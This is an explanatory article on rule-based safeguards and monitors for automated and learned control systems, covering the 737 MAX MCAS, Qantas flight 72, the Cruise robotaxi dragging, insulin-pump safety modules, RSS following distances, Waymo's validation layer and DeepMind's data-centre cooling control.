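The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was simple, explicit automation that could move a major control surface, although its purpose was to correct the feel of the controls rather than to restrain another system.

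The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off with a replacement sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated without anyone noticing. It crashed 13 minutes later. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, again after a sensor failure had triggered MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

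The FAA's (2020) summary of its review describes how one bad reading could lead to a loss of control. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its current position. Pilots could move it back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Suppose each command moved the stabiliser 2 degrees and the pilot moved it back 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch. After ten cycles, the stabiliser would be 5 degrees further out of position. Eventually the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

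The crew were supposed to catch such a failure. After the first crash, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure, but the second crash came four months later. A message telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands. MCAS also now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. With two sensors, software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so MCAS does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. That is acceptable because airliners rarely fly in the conditions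 MCAS is for, but a function that an aircraft can't do without needs at least a third sensor.

The original rule was short enough for any engineer to read, but reading it shows only what it does with a given sensor value. The danger came from the source of that value, how often the rule could repeat, and how fast pilots would respond. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, among other failures by Boeing and the FAA. According to the report, both organisations suggested the aircraft had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as evidence that the regulatory system needed repair.

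### False readings on Qantas flight 72

Three sensors do not guarantee safety either. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings to the flight computers. Two minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

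The command came from the aircraft's flight-envelope protection, a rule-based safeguard that keeps pilots from flying outside safe limits. One of its rules is to lower the nose if the angle of attack is high enough to risk a stall.

Software with three sensors usually takes the middle value, so that one extreme reading has no effect. Airbus avoided this for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, protected by two rules. If either sensor differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.

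When the 1.2 seconds ended, however, the computers accepted one new average without comparing the sensors again. Two short false readings could therefore get past both rules if the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The table shows the sequence Airbus later used to reproduce the first dive in simulation.

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
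| Before the first false reading | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First false reading | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (last good value) |
| Between the false readings | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (last good value) |
| 1.2 seconds after the first began | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees triggered two protections at once. One commanded 4 degrees of elevator movement and the other 6, and the software added them for a total of 10. According to the ATSB, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

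Each flight computer had two channels that did the same calculation and compared the results. Different teams wrote the channels' software, but from the same specification, so both contained the same gap. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, which produced enough disagreement for control to pass to other computers. Those computers used the same algorithm, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes after the first dive.

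Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the design in the early 1990s without finding the gap. The failure was known to have happened only once in over 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB judged that rate acceptable for a failure of this severity. Airbus had also restricted the protections near the ground, where a dive would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if a high reading lasted two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a faulty unit.

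After the accident, Airbus engineers found the exact sequence of inputs that the algorithm had mishandled and redesigned the algorithm. They could hardly have done this with a neural network, which has no single line to correct. Explicit rules make a flaw easier to find and fix, but someone still has to think of the inputs that reveal it.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Designers usually give a backup controller a simple task, such as stopping or pulling over. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled over in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the collision from investigations that Cruise commissioned.

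| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

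The robotaxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to move out of traffic to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. The robotaxi stopped early because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the vehicle's motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

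After a scrape on a busy street, pulling over is sensible, because a stationary car can cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise had already been criticized for vehicles that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But the rule depended on the software describing the situation correctly. A backup can prevent harm only if it starts from a state inside its recoverable set, and with a person under the car, pulling over would have been unsafe however carefully the car steered.

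Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), Cruise said the updated version would have stayed still in the same collision. Cruise has since stopped operating.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car should not wait on a railway crossing, and a taxiing aircraft should not stop on a runway where another is about to land. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and shutting down an engine is a poor fallback when another has already failed. The system therefore needs rules for when each fallback can be used, and a way to tell which one fits the situation.

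If it can't tell, it can wait briefly for help. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, also from 2024, argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second, and remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact. Blocking a lane for another ten seconds would have done very little harm compared with the dragging. An aircraft diving at the ground doesn't have ten seconds, so its designers have to make the choice in advance.

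### Dangers that nobody can write as a rule

A monitor can check any danger that engineers can describe with numbers. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, gives examples for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. One rule limits how far from the centreline the network may place the aircraft. Another raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than about 10 degrees off course for ten seconds, so it ignores brief errors that the steering will correct.

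Choosing the limits for a range check is difficult. In the simulations by He and colleagues, almost every run broke a limit of 30 feet from the centreline, and about half broke a limit of 40 feet. With a large enough limit, every run passed, but the aircraft could leave the runway without an alarm. A range check also can't detect an estimate that is wrong but plausible. If the network places the aircraft 2 metres left of the centreline when it is 8 metres to the right, both numbers may be within the limits.

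Recognising a pedestrian is harder still, because nobody can define one in pixels. A monitor that could recognise every pedestrian would need a learned model, so it would have the same problem it was meant to solve. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder form of this difficulty, in which simple range checks may not be enough to establish that a learned component's output is safe, but a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify.

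#### Checking for any obstacle

One partial remedy is to check whether anything is in the way, without identifying it. This helped in the Cruise collision. The robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, but it still detected something ahead and braked, though too late. According to Koopman, the robotaxi would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

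In Synergistic Simplex, Bansal and colleagues build on a LiDAR check that is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance. With the figures used earlier (*k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres), the check would be certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.25 metres high, only within 5 metres. A car with the same brakes and timing as before would then be guaranteed to stop in time only at speeds up to about 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h. At higher speeds it might still detect the person in time, but the proof would no longer apply.

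#### Using a different kind of sensor

Radar, LiDAR and cameras fail in different conditions. Darkness, for example, affects a camera far more than LiDAR. A second type of sensor can therefore reveal an object that the first misses, but only if the software can interpret its data. All the sensors on a car may also have a blind area close to its body. The robotaxi's bodywork hid much of the pedestrian from its LiDAR at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

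#### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another remedy is a detector that compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image looks too different. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. At that setting, a car that processed ten familiar images a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the errors were independent, because successive images look alike.

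Because the detector looks for unfamiliar images rather than errors, it may also flag a strange image that the network handles correctly and miss an ordinary one that the network misreads. Some older aviation designs rely on the main system to detect its own failure and activate the backup, but Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned perception systems can diagnose their own errors this well.

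#### What the measured error rates show

Reliable error rates for these remedies are scarce. In 2023 Fenn and colleagues reported that engineers had no widely accepted way even to determine how often a learned component fails.

NHTSA examined 1,113 reports in which Cruise had identified a conflict between a vehicle and a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts, or about one in 220, ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused injuries. The vehicle took avoiding action in all five. These figures give a rough idea of how the complete system performs, but Cruise selected the reports, and the figures don't separate the learned model's errors from failures of simpler checks.

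The simulations by Bansal and colleagues are among the few that measure both misses and unneeded stops for a monitor on its own, but they are small. The basic LiDAR check had no collisions in ten runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### Why written advice is harder to bound

A rule can limit a steering angle to a maximum, but written advice is harder to check. If a language model generates the advice "The vibration is within limits, so the aircraft can fly" for a mechanic, a rule can check the number behind this claim against a table. It can't easily check whether the number came from the right bearing, or whether the mechanic had also mentioned metal particles in the oil, which would change the answer.

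Banning dangerous phrases doesn't work well because the same advice can be worded in many ways. Advice to a mechanic can also be dangerous because of what it omits, such as a warning to ground the aircraft. A checker can detect that omission only if it understands the mechanic's question about as well as the model that answered it.

Developers can use a second language model as the checker. It may catch many errors, but if both models learned from similar text, they may make the same mistake about the bearing. A stricter approach is to let the model write its explanation freely but limit its recommendation to a fixed list, such as "fly", "inspect" or "ground". A rule can then block "fly" whenever a sensor reading is over its limit. But the rule doesn't check the explanation, which may persuade the mechanic to ignore something that no sensor measures.

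### Causes that defeat the model and the monitor together

Like a human reviewer, a monitor helps less than expected if it tends to fail in the same cases as the model. Suppose a learned model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the model's failures and the monitor's misses are independent, an accident happens once in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that 1% of the model's failures have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as heavy rain that blinds both. These shared failures alone cause one accident per million hours. The monitor's ordinary misses add about 0.1, so the total is about 1.1, or 11 times the rate with independent failures. The table shows the effect of improving the monitor.

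| Share of failures that defeat both | Accidents per million hours if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 | If it misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.01 |

If 1% of failures affect both the model and its monitor, making the monitor ten times as good reduces accidents by only about 8%. Cutting these shared failures to 0.1% reduces accidents by more than 80%, even with the original monitor.

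It is hard to show that a monitor rarely fails together with the model it checks. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of the model's failures, engineers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the model fails once every 10,000 hours, that would take about 3 million hours. Engineers can save time by causing failures in simulation, but they may not think to simulate a cause that makes both the model and the monitor fail.

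In the Cruise collision, a tracking failure also led the software to choose the wrong fallback, because it diagnosed the type of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just beforehand. Airbus had considered that two angle-of-attack sensors could fail together and outvote the correct one, but judged this extremely improbable. On Qantas 72, however, a single unit produced the false readings, and the flaw shared by both channels was in their specification.

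### The cost of unneeded interventions

An unneeded intervention can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind, and on Qantas 72 the safeguard caused the injuries while the aircraft was flying normally.

Suppose a safeguard intervenes unnecessarily once per 1,000 hours, and each unnecessary intervention has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. That makes one catastrophe per 10 million hours, 100 times aviation's limit of one per billion hours. To meet the limit, the designers would have to reduce unnecessary interventions to one per 100,000 hours, or make each one 100 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

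The safeguard may still be worth having. If the learned model alone would cause an accident every 10,000 hours, and 1% of its failures also defeat the monitor, the safeguard reduces the total to about 1.2 accidents per million hours, including those the safeguard causes. This makes the system about 80 times safer than the model alone. But if a better model alone would cause only one accident in 100 million hours, the same safeguard would make the system about ten times more dangerous. Engineers who improve a model should check whether its old safeguard still prevents more accidents than it causes.

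Making a safeguard miss fewer dangers usually makes it raise more false alarms, and the reverse is also true. For example, if two monitors each miss 1% of dangers, their errors are independent, and either can intervene, they miss only 1 danger in 10,000 but act on false alarms from both. If both must detect a danger before the system intervenes, false alarms become rare, but the system misses about 2% of dangers. With three such monitors, any two of which can intervene together, the system misses about 3 in 10,000, and a false alarm from one monitor doesn't trigger it. Aircraft often carry three sensors for this reason, though the calculation doesn't hold if two of them share a weakness.

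### How engineers reduce these risks

Building the parts differently, an approach called diversity, makes them less likely to fail together. The A330 used five flight control computers of two types, with different hardware and software, in separate locations. This protects well against a broken chip or a coding mistake, but not against an error in a specification that the parts share. A more diverse check would use different information. For example, comparing the angle of attack reading with the aircraft's pitch and direction of flight could have exposed the false value of 50 degrees, which is impossible in level cruise with the nose only slightly raised.

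Engineers can also test the fallback as thoroughly as the system it replaces, including when the fallback's own information is wrong. For a robotaxi, this would mean testing the pull-over after every type of collision, with the collision detector wrong and a dummy under the car. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through that kind of impact as an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety analysis. The argument is persuasive because a fallback operates mainly after something unexpected has happened.

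A rule-based safeguard is easier to design for a narrower operational domain, meaning a smaller range of conditions in which the system may run. At half the speed, a car needs a quarter of the braking distance, so its obstacle check can work at closer range. An unneeded stop is also less dangerous at the lower speed. On a fenced site with no pedestrians, engineers don't have to write rules for many of the situations that are hardest to describe.

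A narrow domain makes a system less useful, which gives companies a reason to widen the domain early. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too soon, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. A narrow domain also needs enforcement. A fixed rule can keep a vehicle inside a mapped area or below a set speed, but a limit such as "no heavy rain" requires the vehicle to recognise heavy rain with sensors that the rain may already have impaired.

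## What do insulin pumps, cars and cooling plants show?

Insulin pumps, driverless cars and data-centre cooling plants all use controllers that predict what will happen next, and all set explicit limits on what those controllers may do. They differ in how quickly a mistake causes harm, whether a safe fallback exists, and how easily engineers can write the limits as numbers.

### How an insulin pump limits a dose

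People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. If they take too little, their glucose rises, and within hours their blood can become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis). If they take too much, their glucose falls too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, unconsciousness and death. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl).

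In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm predicts future glucose levels and chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it. In one common design, a safety module checks each requested dose before it reaches the pump, and reduces or blocks the dose if it predicts that the dose would cause hypoglycaemia. The module serves as the monitor in the Simplex architecture, and the fallback is to deliver less insulin or return to a rate that the patient and doctor set in advance.

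The module has to look ahead because nobody can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it, and it keeps working for several hours. Suppose that glucose is now *G*, one unit of insulin lowers it by *s*, and *I* units from earlier doses have yet to act. Ignoring food, a new dose *u* keeps glucose at 70 or above if

*u* ≤ (*G* − 70)/*s* − *I*

With glucose at 180 mg/dl, *s* = 50 and 1.2 units of insulin yet to act, the limit is 1 unit. But if exercise has made the patient more sensitive and *s* is really 70, that dose would lower glucose to 26, low enough to cause a seizure. A designer who always assumed the higher sensitivity would allow only about 0.4 units.

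Such a cautious limit doesn't allow enough insulin for meals. A meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate might need 6 units, several times what the formula allows, so most systems rely on the user to announce meals. Diabetes specialists call these systems "hybrid closed-loop" because the person handles meals and the algorithm does the rest. "Hybrid" here doesn't refer to combining learning and rules.

A learned model could detect meals instead. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that did this and recommended a dose. The network detected 83.3% of meals, after 26 minutes on average, but about one in six of its detections was false. In the example above, a 3-unit dose for a meal nobody ate would lower glucose by 150 mg/dl. A fixed cap on such doses would prevent this but would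 also leave people with too little insulin for real meals.

### What trials of conventional control found

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ, which combines a conventional predictive algorithm with a hypoglycaemia safety module. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to six months with either Control-IQ or a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control. The Control-IQ group's time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dl than the other group.

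Some of that 13-minute reduction may come from a very simple rule that stops insulin when the pump predicts hypoglycaemia. Some pumps now have this feature, which reduces low readings by itself, but the comparison group's pumps did not. The trial therefore doesn't show how much the rest of the algorithm contributed.

Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which is low blood sugar that requires help from another person. But the Control-IQ group was followed for only about 56 patient-years. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as one severe episode every 19 patient-years, or more than 5,000 a year among 100,000 users.

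One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis because the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, and a limit on doses does not protect against that kind of failure.

In March 2019 the trial also suspended automatic control after a software error was found. In some circumstances, the error stopped insulin for up to several hours or gave a wrong dose when delivery restarted. It caused no serious harm, and the 33 patients affected used their pumps without automatic control for up to four weeks, until an update arrived. Control-IQ's automatic control was easy to switch off as a precaution because patients already knew how to use their pumps without it.

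Later evidence agrees with the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found 11.75 percentage points more time in range, although the reduction in daytime hypoglycaemia could be due to chance. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) studied 9,451 people who had used the system for a year and found that the typical user left automatic control on 94% of the time. The sample excluded people who gave up on the system within the year, so this figure overstates how well it suits everyone who tries it.

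### Neural networks that copy a controller

In 2024 Boris Kovatchev's team at the University of Virginia published a trial of a neural network that chose insulin doses. The team trained it to copy a conventional controller, much as researchers trained networks to copy the ACAS Xu tables. The conventional controller solves an optimisation problem for every dose, which takes a lot of computing for a device as small as a pump. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of the controller's decisions. It computed a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with the conventional controller's 8.3.

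In a study reported in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults stayed in a hotel and used a neural-network controller and the original controller in turn. Their blood glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. When both controllers received the same inputs, their insulin doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour. There were no adverse events.

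This study tested whether the neural-network copy worked, and it was far too small to establish safety. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 18 supervised hours on each controller and notes that the study lacked the statistical power to show formally that the network was no worse. The network controlled insulin for a total of about 11 patient-days. At 95% confidence, a run that short without an adverse event is compatible with a rate of one event every four patient-days.

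The 2025 abstract of *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* describes a second trial, which tested a similar network in daily life rather than in a hotel. The trial compared a week of usual care with a week on a system called AIDANET in six adults. AIDANET's network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, about a 300th of what the previous version required.

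| Controller | People using it | Time on it, each | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ (conventional) | 112 | 26 weeks | 71%, against 59% without automatic control |
| Hotel trial (neural network) | 15 | 18 hours | 86%, against 87% with the controller it copied |
| AIDANET (neural network) | 6 | 7 days | 68% when users announced no meals |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows because the participants, meals and surroundings differed. The two networks controlled insulin for only about 53 patient-days, compared with more than 20,000 for Control-IQ.

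In a check on past data, 99% of the small doses that AIDANET's network chose were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and there was no difference when glucose was below 70. The match below 70 is encouraging, but the dose that causes hypoglycaemia usually comes earlier, while glucose is still normal or high. The remaining 1% also matters, because it amounts to about three doses a day if the pump gives one every five minutes, and the review doesn't give the largest difference.

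#### Which safety rules stayed outside

A dose cap enforced outside the network would protect against a rare large error. Rodrigues and colleagues report that Kovatchev's team stressed the need for external safety supervision. Their review doesn't specify which rules provided that supervision in the hotel trial, so the trial is weak evidence for any particular way of dividing control between the network and its safeguards. AIDANET's users also had remote safety monitoring.

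Other trials in the review describe their safeguards more fully. The PEPPER system learned from a patient's past meals to recommend insulin doses, and separate safety limits constrained a median of 5% of its recommendations. At four recommendations a day, that is one intervention every five days. Such measurements from daily life are rare, but this one doesn't show how many of the interventions were necessary. PEPPER did not significantly improve the share of time that patients' blood glucose stayed within the target range.

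In a trial of two systems that adjust insulin for exercise, the safeguard was itself a neural network that stopped the insulin when it predicted low glucose. Both systems had the same safeguard, so comparing them couldn't show whether it helped.

A third design used a learned model for speech recognition but not for calculating the dose. A voice assistant asked people with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose reading, and rules that doctors had approved calculated the new dose. After eight weeks, 81% of its users had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of those receiving standard care. The trial was small, and much of the benefit probably came from adjusting doses more often (7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6). If speech recognition gets a number wrong, the rules can still calculate a harmful dose, but a rule can limit how much the dose changes in one day.

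Research is moving beyond models that copy an existing controller. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists a 16-person trial in which AIDANET gains a dosing module trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers can check a copy against the original controller, but they have no reference for a module that learns its own strategy, so the outside limits become more important. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* describes a 40-person trial, due to finish in July 2026, that compares AIDANET with and without announced meals. The results will help show how much control over mealtime insulin people can safely give to the system.

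### A formula for following distance

The safety of an insulin dose depends mostly on one person's body, but a car's safety also depends on what other drivers do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to deal with this dependence on other drivers. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

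RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash, provided other drivers behave within reasonable limits. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

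For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the stopping distance from the earlier braking example, with the response time *τ* in place of the interval between checks. The last term is how far the car in front will travel before it stops, where *w* is its speed and *c* is the hardest it is assumed to brake.

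With the earlier figures, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 42.8 metres to stop. If the car in front is also moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 17.8 metres. If the gap falls below that, the following car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again.

The proof works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores it or stops the car in time. Repeating this step covers a journey of any length. The car has a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest one, so the computer doesn't have to consider every combination of vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that cars following the model along a lane do not collide.

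#### Choosing the assumptions

Choosing *c* means choosing how cautious to be. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when RSS assumed 8, the gap needed is 22.8 metres, and a car following 17.8 metres behind would hit it at about 7 m/s. Assuming harder braking prevents this but requires a longer gap. The most cautious assumption is that the car in front could stop instantly, which requires 42.8 metres. With cars 5 metres long, increasing the gap from 17.8 to 42.8 metres would cut a lane's capacity at this speed from about 3,160 cars an hour to 1,510.

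Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since the values determine what drivers and machines may assume about each other. An advantage of a written rule is that officials can debate whether 8 m/s² is reasonable, which they could hardly do with the weights of a neural network.

To apply the formula, the vehicle must also detect a car in front and measure its distance. The proposal relies on independent sensing systems for this. According to it, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate them to a target of one death per billion hours. The arithmetic is plausible if the systems' errors are independent. By the 3/*λ* calculation, 100,000 hours without a dangerous error would show that each system errs less than about once in 30,000 hours, and two such systems would err together about once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one system's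 errors also affected the other, they would err together about once in 3 million hours, about 300 times the target rate.

### Running a second system beside a learned driver

Car makers increasingly use end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. Some now put a separate system beside the model.

NVIDIA supplies such a design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a US launch planned for 2026. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, while a conventional "classical safety stack" runs in parallel to provide redundancy and keep the car within set limits. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcement how the system resolves conflicts between the two, which is a crucial detail in a hybrid design. The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The driver is a third check, but a person who rarely needs to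 intervene may be slow to do so.

Waymo's driverless robotaxis have a separate validation layer that checks each path the learned model proposes, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The same article describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. The layer is therefore partly learned, though the limits it applies may be explicit rules.

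A rule can state that two vehicles must not occupy the same space, but applying it two seconds ahead requires predicting where the other vehicle will be. A simple monitor would have to act on the worst case, so it would brake constantly in city traffic. A learned predictor avoids many of these unneeded interventions but lacks the guarantee that makes a simple monitor attractive.

It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the same part of its foundation model generates paths and produces signals for validating them. If the layer depends heavily on those signals, it relies on the kind of upstream output that Bansal and colleagues exclude from their monitor, and it could miss a pedestrian that the model missed. Waymo does use cameras, LiDAR and radar, which makes the model less likely to miss a pedestrian.

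Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate, or produce false outputs. Waymo competes with companies that rely on such systems, but his warning fits what is known about learned models.

#### What the crash figures can't separate

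Waymo reported in December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence that the whole system works well where Waymo operates it, but it doesn't measure how much the validation layer contributes.

Waymo's crash rate does not show how much the rule-based layer contributes to safety. Suppose Waymo's cars had one serious crash over a distance where human drivers would have had ten. The learned driver might have caused ten by itself, with the layer preventing nine, or it might have caused only one, with the layer preventing none. Waymo's sensors, detailed maps and choice of cities also affect the crash rate.

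Switching the validation layer off in some cars would settle the question, but it would be reckless. Waymo could instead publish how often the layer rejects a path, and simulate what would have happened without the rejection. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may be wrong for another, because other road users may react to unusual behaviour in ways that it doesn't model. A car would drive differently without the layer, so a simulator that is accurate for cars with it may be wrong for cars without it.

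### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Computers in a data centre turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a cooling plant has to remove. The best combination of pumps, chillers and cooling towers depends on the weather and on how hard the computers are working. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings to the plant's operators, who checked and carried out each change.

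*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the system's recommendations useful and learned from them, for example, to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the operators asked whether the system could do it. A controller that updates its settings every five minutes makes up to 288 decisions a day, and someone who had to approve all of them would soon do so out of habit.

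In the newer system, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use. The software then chooses the actions that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Several checks stand between that choice and the plant:

- The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence.
- It compares the chosen actions with a list of limits that the operators wrote.
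- The plant's local control system checks the actions again, against its own limits, before carrying them out.

If the AI still breaks a limit, continuous monitoring should detect it and gradually move the plant to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. The confidence estimate is probably the weakest of these protections because it comes from the same software that may be wrong. The local check is stronger because a fault in the AI's software doesn't have to affect it. The check runs at the plant, while the AI runs in the cloud.

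The reported saving in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. This saving is measured against the plants' own past performance, so some of the gain may come from other changes made in those months. The figures also cover only cooling. If cooling used a tenth of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving would reduce the total by 3%, which is still a lot of energy at Google's scale.

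Google deliberately set narrower limits than the equipment required, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. The system had already moved from giving advice to controlling the plant, and its control would expand each time the operators relaxed a limit. Even a seemingly minor change to a limit lets the model run the plant in conditions where nobody has yet observed it doing so.

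Learned controllers can also learn by trial and error on cooling systems, which would be too dangerous for a car learning to brake on a busy street. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, reported that a controller learned within a few hours to regulate temperature and airflow safely on the server floor of a large data centre.

### Why cooling was the easiest case

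| | Insulin pump | Driverless car | Data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a mistake to harm | Usually tens of minutes to hours | Often a few seconds | Usually minutes or longer |
| Fallback | Reduce or stop insulin, or return to a preset rate | Brake, stop or pull over | Return to the ordinary control rules |
| When the fallback is unsafe | If insulin stays off for hours | If stopping or moving endangers someone | Rarely |
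| Limit as a number | Keep glucose above 70 mg/dl | Keep a minimum distance | Keep temperature below a maximum |
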